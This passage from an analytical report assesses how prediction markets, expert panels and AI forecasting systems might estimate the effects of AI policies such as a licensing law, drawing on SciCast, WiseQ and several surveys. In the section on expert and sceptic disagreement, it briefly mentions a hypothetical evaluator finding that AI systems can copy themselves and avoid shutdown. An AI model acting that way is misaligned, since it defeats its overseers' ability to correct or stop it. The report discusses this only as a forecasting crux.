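George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) reports that in a two-year test on geopolitical questions, the team's method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts. The team's market, DAGGRE, had conditional bets for only the last eight of its 20 months, so most of that result must come from ordinary betting. A simple average is also a weak benchmark. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament in which DAGGRE competed, and the US government's page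 *ACE Forecasting* reports that opinion surveys, with better algorithms for combining the answers, outperformed prediction markets.

### SciCast, 2013–2015

DAGGRE closed in May 2013, and IARPA paid the same university to build a successor, SciCast, for questions about science and technology. SciCast opened that November, and Hanson's post *Announcing* says the team rewrote the software to handle ten times as many users and questions. Example questions in IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* include the price of Google Glass at its public release and whether a military research programme would reach its third phase by June 2015.

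SciCast reached the size its funder wanted, but its forecasts were spread thinly across questions. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports 130,000 forecasts by 10,000 participants on 1,200 questions over 540 days. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reports about 200 forecasts a day on about 800 questions, or an average of one forecast per question every four days. DAGGRE's questions received forecasts at least three times as often.

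At first SciCast could not pay its participants. When the team later tested rewards, small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015 the team rewarded accuracy instead, offering $2,250 to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135, a total of $64,125.

Twardy reports the average error on 619 completed questions, where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. SciCast scored 0.3 without prizes and 0.1 with them. The prizes were well worth the money if they caused the improvement, but part of it could have come without them, because the contest came in SciCast's second year, when forecasters had more practice and some questions may have been close to settling.

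According to IARPA's summary, independent testing found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks, but the typical improvement is unclear. None of these figures separates conditional forecasts from plain ones, so they can't show whether the links people added between questions improved the forecasts. They do show that a large combinatorial market can run for 18 months and produce reasonable forecasts.

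SciCast ended because its money ran out. IARPA had scheduled the programme to finish in June 2015. Wikipedia's *SciCast* says the site was expected to reopen that autumn with a new sponsor, but had not by January 2016. A market on H, the major harm event in the invented example, would need a sponsor until 2032.

### The 2012 US election market

The best evidence about links between questions comes from WiseQ, a play-money game that Microsoft researchers ran for the seven weeks before the 2012 US election. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes the game. Players received 1,400 points each and built bets from menus, such as "Democrats will win the presidential election in both Ohio and Virginia". The game allowed millions of different predictions of this kind. Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 traded.

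| What people bet on | People | Average purchases each |
|---|---|---|
| President, in the nation or one state | 413 | 3.87 |
| Senate and House | 176 | 3.12 |
| Combinations of presidential results | 150 | 3.12 |
| Number of electoral votes | 63 | 1.79 |
| Governors | 47 | 1.49 |
| Economic statistics | 37 | 1.54 |
| Combinations across different offices | 12 | 1.50 |

A third of the traders bet on combinations, and about one purchase in six was a combination. But they mostly combined states that were already in the news. The 12 most popular combinations together attracted about 14,000 points, compared with 43,663 for the question of who would win the presidency. Only 12 people combined results from different offices, and those bets are the nearest equivalent to a question that links a law to an accident.

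More than half of the 514 different bets had only one buyer. Without a market maker, most of those buyers would have found nobody to bet with, which supports Hanson's original argument for having one.

#### How the forecasts compared

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ's prices with PredictWise, a site that combined polls, other betting markets and a statistical model. WiseQ was more accurate on the 51 presidential contests (50 states and Washington, DC) for most of the period. It was slightly less accurate on the 33 Senate races.

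The comparison for pairs of states is more interesting, because a combinatorial market should do well there. PredictWise didn't publish forecasts for pairs, so the researchers derived them in two ways. They first treated results in different states as independent. They then ranked the states by Obama's chances and assumed that he could win a state only if he also won every state ranked above it. Under this ranking rule, if he had a 55% chance in one state and a 40% chance in another, he would have a 40% chance of winning both, a 15% chance of winning only the first, and a 45% chance of winning neither. The ranking rule beat independence throughout, and WiseQ's lead over PredictWise was larger on pairs than on single states.

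The researchers deserve much of the credit for this because they chose the opening prices, which for pairs included a setting for how closely two states' results would follow each other. The opening prices for the presidential races were already very accurate, and even the best choice of b would have improved on them only slightly. Traders added more on the Senate, House and governors' races, where the opening prices were worse. All of these results come from a single election night, when forecasting errors in different states tend to go the same way.

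Dudík and colleagues tested whether the links helped by replaying the same trades through two simulated markets. In one, a bet on a state also changed the prices of related bets, and in the other every question was separate. On the logarithmic score, the linked market was more accurate for presidential races, for other races and for the bets people had made. On the quadratic score, linking clearly helped only for the Senate, House and governors' races, and the separate markets were slightly more accurate on presidential ones. The replay assumes that people would have placed much the same bets at different prices, which is doubtful but hard to avoid.

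Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) tested a market maker on real bets from the 2010 US college basketball tournament. It removed contradictory prices more thoroughly, and its forecasts were more accurate. Hanson had criticised WiseQ for allowing contradictions between its prices, often large ones, so this result suggests that WiseQ might also have done better if its software had removed more of them.

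In the replay, the best value of b, the liquidity parameter, was about 3,000 for presidential questions and about 20 for the Senate, House and governors' races, where far fewer people traded. The actual market used between 350 and 1,000 for all questions. In an AI policy market, the question of whether Congress passes a bill might need a b many times larger than the question of whether harm occurs if the bill becomes law. Separate market makers can each have their own b, as WiseQ's could have, but an LMSR over one joint distribution has only one.

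#### Conditional forecasts from the election market

On 4 October 2012, the morning after the first presidential debate, WiseQ gave Mitt Romney a 17% chance of winning the election. It also gave each candidate's chance if he won a particular swing state:

| State | Obama's chance if he won it | Romney's chance if he won it |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | over 90% | 41% |
| Florida | 95% | 32% |
| Virginia | 92% | 31% |

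Obama won all three states and the presidency. The results therefore provide evidence only about the first column, because Romney never met the conditions in the second. A called-off bet on Romney winning the presidency if he won Ohio would have returned everyone's stake.

Dudík and colleagues suggest that campaigns could use such figures to decide where to spend money. This is risky because the figures don't isolate the effect of winning a state. Winning Ohio would have raised Romney's chance of the presidency from 17% to 41%, partly by giving him its electoral votes and partly because a candidate who wins Ohio is probably doing well everywhere. Extra advertising in Ohio would help him win those votes but wouldn't improve his standing in other states. A legislator who compares the chance of harm with and without a licensing law faces the same problem.

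### Multi-event bets on large exchanges

Kalshi began selling bets on combinations of events in 2025. Most combine sports results, such as a team's win and a player's score. These bets, which bookmakers call parlays, pay only if every part comes true. The customer chooses the events, and professional trading firms quote a price for that combination and take the other side of the bet. Buyers are mostly sports fans who want a large payout from a small stake.

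In principle, an analyst could recover conditional probabilities from these prices. Suppose an exchange sold T, the licensing law, for 22 cents, H for 20.36 cents, and "T and H" for 6.56 cents. Dividing 6.56 by 22 gives the chance of harm with the law. Subtracting 6.56 from 20.36 and dividing by 78 gives the chance without it. But the answer depends heavily on how the seller prices the combination:

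| How the seller prices "T and H" | Price | Implied chance of H with the law | Implied chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 6.56 cents | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| As if T and H were unrelated | 4.48 cents | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Correctly, plus a 20% margin | 7.87 cents | 35.8% | 16.0% |

In the second row, the seller has multiplied the prices of the two parts. The analyst would find no connection between the law and harm, but only because the seller assumed there was none. In the third row, the seller's profit margin greatly widens the gap between the two conditional probabilities. Margins grow quickly with the number of events. If a seller adds 5% to each part of a four-part bet, the whole bet costs about 22% more than its fair price.

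An analyst who can also get a quote for "T and not H" can remove a margin that is the same percentage on both quotes. With a 20% margin, the two combinations cost 7.87 and 18.53 cents. Dividing the first by their sum gives 29.8%, the correct conditional probability. This method fails if the seller adds a larger margin to less likely events, which is a sensible precaution for a seller who knows less than the buyer.

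Errors also grow when the condition is unlikely. A one-cent error in the price of "T and H" changes the implied chance of harm with the law by 4.5 percentage points when T costs 22 cents, and by 20 points when T costs 5 cents.

These bets also don't make up a combinatorial market in the sense used so far, because the exchange keeps no joint distribution. When one price changes, traders have to adjust related prices themselves. They do that for popular sports, where correcting mistakes is profitable and results arrive within hours. Since sport dominates trading on Kalshi, a combination involving an AI law would probably get few and poor quotes.

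### Applying the results to AI policy

WiseQ settled within seven weeks, DAGGRE's questions usually settled within a year, and about half of SciCast's settled within its 18 months. This let forecasters see how well they were doing and improve, and poor forecasters ran out of points. H wouldn't settle until the start of 2032, so a bad forecaster could keep influencing its price for five years. Success on questions that settle sooner, such as whether a particular bill gets a committee vote, would be some evidence of skill, though a person can understand Congress well and know little about AI accidents.

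Opening prices would be a bigger problem than they were in 2012. The Microsoft researchers could base theirs on polls and decades of election results, and much of their forecast came from those starting prices. Nobody has comparable data on AI licensing laws. The sponsor's opening estimate of harm given the law would be a guess, and the trials suggest that few people would correct it. If AI policy attracts a crowd like WiseQ's, hundreds of people will bet on whether the law passes and perhaps a dozen on what happens if it does.

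Even if they did come, checking their conditional forecasts would take a long time. Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether events with a conditional forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That takes about 84 settled forecasts. If each policy has a 22% chance of adoption, like T, the sponsor needs about 380 conditional questions to get that many. This would test only whether the conditional probabilities are accurate, not whether the gap between two conditional prices matches the effect of a decision. None of the trials tested the latter, and most of their conditions, such as a candidate winning Ohio, were events that the people reading the prices could not choose.

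The Middle East market is also a warning, because it was cancelled in 2003 for political reasons before anyone could test it. The definition of H includes an event in which an AI system kills more than 50 people, and newspapers could easily describe a bet on H as a way to profit from those deaths. Play money would soften the objection, and SciCast's experience suggests a sponsor could combine it with prizes for accuracy. But the prizes would still go to people who had correctly predicted the deaths, so a sponsor that depends on public money should expect this criticism before the market opens.

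## What expert panels have forecast about AI policies

A sponsor who expects only a dozen people to bet on harm under a licensing law could ask a dozen people directly instead of running a market. Researchers have surveyed panels this way about AI risks and AI policies several times since 2023. They recruit experts, skilled forecasters or both, ask them questions one at a time, and usually report the median answer. These panels are not combinatorial markets, because nobody trades and no shared joint distribution keeps the answers consistent, but they are the main source of published conditional forecasts about AI policy.

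### Learning of a law and imposing one

An organiser can ask a panel either a conditional or a causal question about T, the licensing law in the invented example. The conditional question is "If you learned that the law was in force, what chance would you give to major harm?" The causal question is "If Congress imposed the law, whatever else was going on, what would the chance of major harm be?" Someone who believed the example's numbers would answer 29.8% to the conditional question and 17.6% (0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.08) to the causal one. The conditional answer is higher because an early incident makes the law more likely.

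In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts, which came from five or six people per question. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which ran a language model in a loop so that it could pursue a goal by itself, had just appeared. Participants worried that these agents would keep improving the code around the model. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% if models could freely call their own programming interface (API), and at 67% if a US policy stopped them from doing so. They put the chance of such a policy by 2027 at 7%.

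Aldred concluded that raising the chance of API restrictions could be a high-impact intervention, which treats the 23-point gap as a policy effect. The workshop's other answers suggest a smaller one. Participants also considered export controls that would make it illegal to open-source a powerful language model. They gave a 5% chance to both policies, and put self-improvement at 60% if both were in place. So 5 of the 7 percentage points in which API restrictions exist also include export controls. Solving for the remaining 2 points gives

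(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.02 = 0.845

On these numbers, API restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement from 90% to about 85%. This estimate is fragile because it drops to 76% if the chance of both policies was really 4%, and different people may have answered each question. But the 67% figure probably includes the effect of another policy as well as that of API restrictions.

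Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about the causal effects of policies in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast economic growth and the share of people in the labour force under each of six policies and under none of them. The questions were worded conditionally, asking what would happen if the United States implemented a policy by the end of 2026, but the instructions told participants to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances that might lead to its adoption.

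The instruction matters because many participants thought that rapid AI progress would make some of the policies more likely, especially a universal basic income. Economists expected annual growth of 2.5% to 2030 with no new policy, or 3% if AI progressed rapidly. If the government adopted a basic income only when AI progressed rapidly, a correct conditional forecast would show 3% growth with a basic income. That is half a percentage point above the general forecast, even though the economists thought a basic income would not affect growth.

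One of the six policies resembled a compute threshold. It would tax an organisation $50 for every megawatt-hour of electricity its AI systems used above 100,000 a year, and give the revenue to consumers. A company that used a million megawatt-hours would pay $45 million, which would add about a third to its electricity bill at average US prices. Data centres above one megawatt would also have to install certified meters and report their use every month.

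| Group | Median effect of the tax on annual growth to 2030 | Share who support it | Median chance of adoption by end-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0 | 30.5% | 6.6% |
| AI professionals | −0.1 points | 42.3% | 9.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0 | 44.7% | 1% |
| General public | 0 | 55.2% | 15% |

Some economists thought the tax was too small to matter or easy to avoid. Others expected companies to move data centres abroad. A few argued that it would do much more damage if AI progressed rapidly, because it would then be a tax on the economy's main input. The survey covered only growth and work, so it doesn't estimate whether taxing compute would make AI safer.

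### Holding the danger fixed

A panel can also reduce confusion between the two questions by holding the main confounder constant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that did this. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the risk would change if AI acquired certain abilities, and if governments and companies responded.

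| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI does so, but safeguards and mandatory screening are in place | 0.4% |

The package of safeguards would require AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and to defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Major economies would also make companies that sell synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. Based on the experts' forecasts, the package would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI capability adds.

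The last two rows of the table assume the same AI capability, so comparing them is fairer than comparing all futures with safeguards to all futures without them. Dangerous AI would make both safeguards and epidemics more likely, so the broader comparison could have made safeguards look harmful. The equivalent in the invented example is to compare only futures with an early incident, where the chance of harm is 40% with the law and 50% without it. Some confounding could remain. For example, a participant might have imagined that governments required screening only after a narrow escape from a home-made virus, and raised the risk accordingly.

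Because the measures were bundled, a legislator can't work out from the 0.4% figure how much each one contributes. This matters for AI regulation because a government could require screening of genetic orders without regulating AI.

Another large panel study used much vaguer conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see how the group answered, and answer again. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over 2025–2030. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results, the question began "Assuming Business as Usual", meaning that governments and organisations would carry on as they were and add no measures aimed at AI. The other scenario was "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts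 to address the risks.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. These figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise substantially.

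The mitigations in the study don't correspond to any particular law, so some experts may have had licensing in mind and others voluntary testing. Someone judging the forecasts in 2030 also couldn't decide which scenario came true, because it is unclear whether California's SB 53 or September's industry accord would count as a pragmatic mitigation or as business as usual.

The study also leaves out how the risks are related. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10%, if they all happen in the same futures, or as high as 100%, if they overlap as little as possible. If the risks were independent, it would be 85%. A legislator deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which figure is closest, and finding out requires asking about combinations of risks.

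### Slow and rapid progress

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They did so for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert's answers were:

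| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

The slow column averages over every reason AI progress might be slow, including a law, a recession, a shortage of electricity or a technical obstacle that nobody can get past. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a law that slows AI development. Participants did give a causal reason for the gap, since they thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But a world in which AI turned out to be hard to build is probably safer than one in which companies know how to build it and are held back by law, especially if the law applies in only one country.

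The estimates in the rapid column also include the chance that governments step in with new laws. Some participants expected alarming events to bring protective rules before deaths reached 10% of the population. Subtracting a policy's benefits from these estimates would therefore count some of those benefits twice.

### Policies that follow disasters

Participants in the 2023 workshop roughly estimated how strongly a disaster affects policy, the link between W and T in the invented example. They gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the compute used in training runs by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that a warning shot would win support for policies that politicians had considered too extreme.

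The workshop's definition of a moderate catastrophe makes its estimate hard to use. Aldred explains that an event qualified if it led a head of state, senior minister or national security adviser from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public. Participants put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that killed over 10% of the world's population. An event is more likely to meet the first definition in futures where politicians are already paying attention, and laws would be more likely in those futures even if the disaster changed nobody's mind. Defining the event by deaths or damage, as W does, avoids this problem.

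Participants were also unsure that compute restrictions would reduce racing between companies. They gave a 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the frontier in 2030 with restrictions, and 51% without, partly because restrictions would stop the leaders from pulling ahead by using more compute. The group that discussed this still thought the benefit of a slower pace would outweigh the harm from any extra competition.

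### What has settled since

Enough time has passed to compare some of the workshop's dated forecasts with events:

| Forecast in 2023 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on training compute by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | No |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Arguably yes, in 2023–24 |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |
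| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in 2024 |

The reporting forecast proved wrong within months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a question that required the rule to be in force on a particular date could have resolved differently. Whether the forecast about the labs was right depends on what counts as a commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had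 set. A strict definition might require a promise to slow down now, instead of one that applies only in an emergency.

These results test the unconditional forecasts much better than the conditional ones. The 30% forecast can be scored only if a judge rules that a moderate catastrophe occurred in time. Otherwise it is void, like a called-off bet. The 67% forecast of self-improvement under API restrictions will almost certainly be void too, because the United States has adopted no such policy. The workshop's report also gives no date or test for self-improvement, so even the 90% forecast would be hard to score.

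Participants in the biorisk study considered what would happen if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the 2028 epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach it until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

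An expert who still held the conditional forecast should therefore have raised the estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Neither number can be tested in a reasonable time. 2028 will very probably pass without an epidemic, an outcome with a 98.5% chance under the higher estimate and a 99.7% chance under the lower one. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, it would take 46 years for the chance of seeing such an epidemic to reach 50%.

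The economic survey's forecasts will be hard to check after 31 December, the deadline for adopting its six policies. The median economist gave none of them more than a 15% chance of adoption, and forecasts about the effects of policies that aren't adopted can't be scored. If a policy is adopted, growth in 2030 can be measured, but not what it would have been without the policy. The largest median effect economists forecast was 0.3 percentage points, from a $120 billion-a-year federal programme to speed up AI research. Their combined forecasts for growth ran from about 0.7% to 4.6%, so ordinary economic fluctuations would hide an effect of 0.3 points.

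Participants had no financial reason to get these numbers right. Karger and colleagues paid the experts $100 an hour and the superforecasters $60, and awarded prizes for the best written reasoning. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, about 3%, completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but couldn't adjust for any unusual interest in AI among respondents.

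LEAP's forecast about government action is easier to score because it is unconditional. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question covered only initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A question about access would have resolved as yes almost immediately. Forecasters who expected an early restriction had cited Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model and the EU enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026. Those who expected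 a late one thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, leaving governments less reason to intervene.

The invented 22% chance of a US licensing law by the end of 2028 looks high compared with these forecasts, because the experts gave about the same chance that at least one of three governments would restrict even one release. The events aren't strictly comparable, though, since a licensing law could be in force for years before the regulator refused anyone a license.

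### Conditional pairs on public websites

On forecasting sites, anyone can make conditional forecasts, not just a selected panel. Metaculus has conditional pairs, which link a "parent" question such as T to a "child" question such as H. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent settles as yes and once assuming it settles as no. When the parent settles, the site cancels the forecast whose assumption was false, and it scores the other when the child settles. Manifold, which uses play money, offers called-off bets in markets whose titles begin "Conditional on".

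These questions are strictly conditional because the scoring rewards forecasters for reporting the probability of H in futures where T happens. Forecasters who gave the causal answer of 17.6% instead of 29.8% would expect a worse score, even if they thought readers wanted the causal answer.

As with separate markets, nothing keeps a pair's forecasts consistent with the site's other questions, such as a question on H alone. Metaculus has no bets, so nobody can profit by correcting a mismatch. A trader on Manifold could, but would have to notice the mismatch and tie up play money until 2032.

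There is little evidence on how accurate such conditional forecasts are. Each pair has one forecast that assumes the law passes and one that assumes it doesn't, and at most one of them can be scored. Because these laws rarely pass, it is usually the less interesting forecast, the one without the law. Accuracy on conditions that often come true, such as a candidate winning a primary, would be only indirect evidence of accuracy on such laws.

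### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

A policy's value depends on the size of the risk it reduces, and panels disagree most about the worst risks. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading and arguing, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group lowered its estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.12%.

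Suppose both groups agreed that a licensing law would halve this risk. The law would lower the worried group's estimate by 10 percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.06, so the worried group could support an expensive law that the sceptics oppose. Reporting a single median for the whole panel would hide this difference.

The groups' forecasts are much closer for less extreme events. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. These are close to the invented 20% for H, though H covers only three years and has a damage threshold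 a hundred times lower. In the biorisk study, too, the generalists' answers resembled the experts'.

In the economic survey, superforecasters gave Congress a lower chance of adopting each of the six policies than the other groups did. They put retraining support at 3.5%, while economists said 10% and the public 20%. If the year ends without a compute tax, their 1% forecast will be the most accurate of the four groups'. Knowing how rarely large proposals become law within a year or so may be more useful for this question than knowing economics. It is less clear that relying on past frequencies helps with forecasting AI capabilities, since both the experts and the generalists in the biorisk study expected advances years later than they happened.

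The smallest probabilities may also depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, cites an experiment that the institute published in 2023. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The institute is testing how much framing affects LEAP's answers. Until the results are out, the size of the gap between the 0.08% and 1% risks of catastrophe by 2030 is less reliable than its direction, which is that experts consider rapid progress more dangerous.

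The worried participants and the sceptics also looked for nearer events that would change their minds, such as an evaluator finding that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that one of the best questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by 2030. It noted that the events are surely related, since an AI that seeks power is more likely to appear if AI can write and deploy other AI. The researchers had not asked how strongly the events were related, so they could not say how either group would respond to several of them happening at once.

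## AI forecasters as a source of conditional forecasts

A joint distribution over ten yes/no questions has 1,024 combinations of answers, too many for a person to fill in by hand. Superforecasters in the conditional-tree study spent 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. At that rate, one person would need about 341 hours to cover every combination, which would cost $20,480 at the $60 an hour that superforecasters earned in the economic survey.

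An AI system can make conditional forecasts for the price of computing time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price 1,024 forecasts cost $8,192, and a company can run them all at once. The actual cost should be lower, because research for one branch can be reused for the others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already offer conditional forecasts. Unlike conditional markets, these companies have no stakes to refund when a condition fails.

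The invented licensing example needs only seven forecasts: the chance of W, the chance of T with and without W, and the chance of H for each of the four combinations of W and T. Multiplying the forecasts along each path gives the joint distribution, as before, and the result is always internally consistent. It is harder to tell whether the seven forecasts are accurate.

### Ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates half of the questions from data such as share prices and conflict statistics, and the other half come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi AI's system as the leader and found no statistically significant difference between the system's accuracy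 and the superforecasters' (one-sided p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close enough to count as equal. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models.

The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024. The benchmark compares their forecasts with those of newer AI systems by adjusting for the difficulty of each question, and the institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

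Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters more directly, because both answer the same questions at about the same time. Each season it picks the ten best bots on one set of questions, then compares their combined forecast with that of ten professionals on another set. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score on a yes/no question that settles as yes is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative average means the professionals did better.

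This is the LMSR's profit formula with a different multiplier. The last column below therefore shows what a trader would earn by moving the price of a yes/no question from the bots' forecast to the professionals', assuming b is $10,000 and the gap is the season's average.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Profit from correcting the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | $1,130 |
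| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | $890 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | $1,770 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | $2,003 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | $125 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | $26 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for the spring, based on 99 questions, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

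*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville works with Preseen, but wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

All of this is good evidence about events a few months away. It is weaker evidence about H, which covers 2029–2031.

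### The price in the prompt

ForecastBench's prompt for each market question includes the price on the original site ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant could do fairly well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to the institute's July announcement partly for this reason, noting that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

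In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a copier would do. The analysis uses the benchmark's Brier Index, on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster, market questions only | Score |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
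| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entrants that had at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price given in the prompt. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Dominus thinks it fair to report these two results uncorrected because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. The best forecasters, human and AI, therefore probably improve a little on a market's price, while most AI systems make it worse.

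The institute had already disclosed most of this. Its original paper reported that the best models on market questions all had access to the crowd's forecast, and its July announcement described the results as closer to parity than to an AI victory. The institute told Dominus that entrants can use search tools, so they should be judged against the market's latest price. Dominus accepts that and objects mainly to how other people repeat the parity claim.

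The criticism matters for a policy market because there may be no useful price on H given T. The baseline models did little better than guessing without a price, though they also lack the research tools that stronger entrants use. The Metaculus results are more reassuring because the professionals' forecasts were hidden.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system tested on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. This can happen when the system and the traders make different mistakes.

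### Conditional questions

Good results on ordinary questions don't guarantee good conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on both in about late 2025, and Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on the conditional questions, which they seemed not to fully understand. He gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how much the error would matter to a legislator.

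The models of late 2026 are much stronger. The experts Alexander spoke to expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models do. They wouldn't guess whether AI systems were now better than an average clever person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark and expects results within months.

Alexander also asked whether an AI could go further and forecast a policy's effect. One approach is to add the likely confounders to the list of questions, then compare branches that differ only in the policy. In the licensing example, this means comparing futures with the same answer for W. Ten such variables produce 1,024 branches, so each forecast must take little time and money. At least one company already tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

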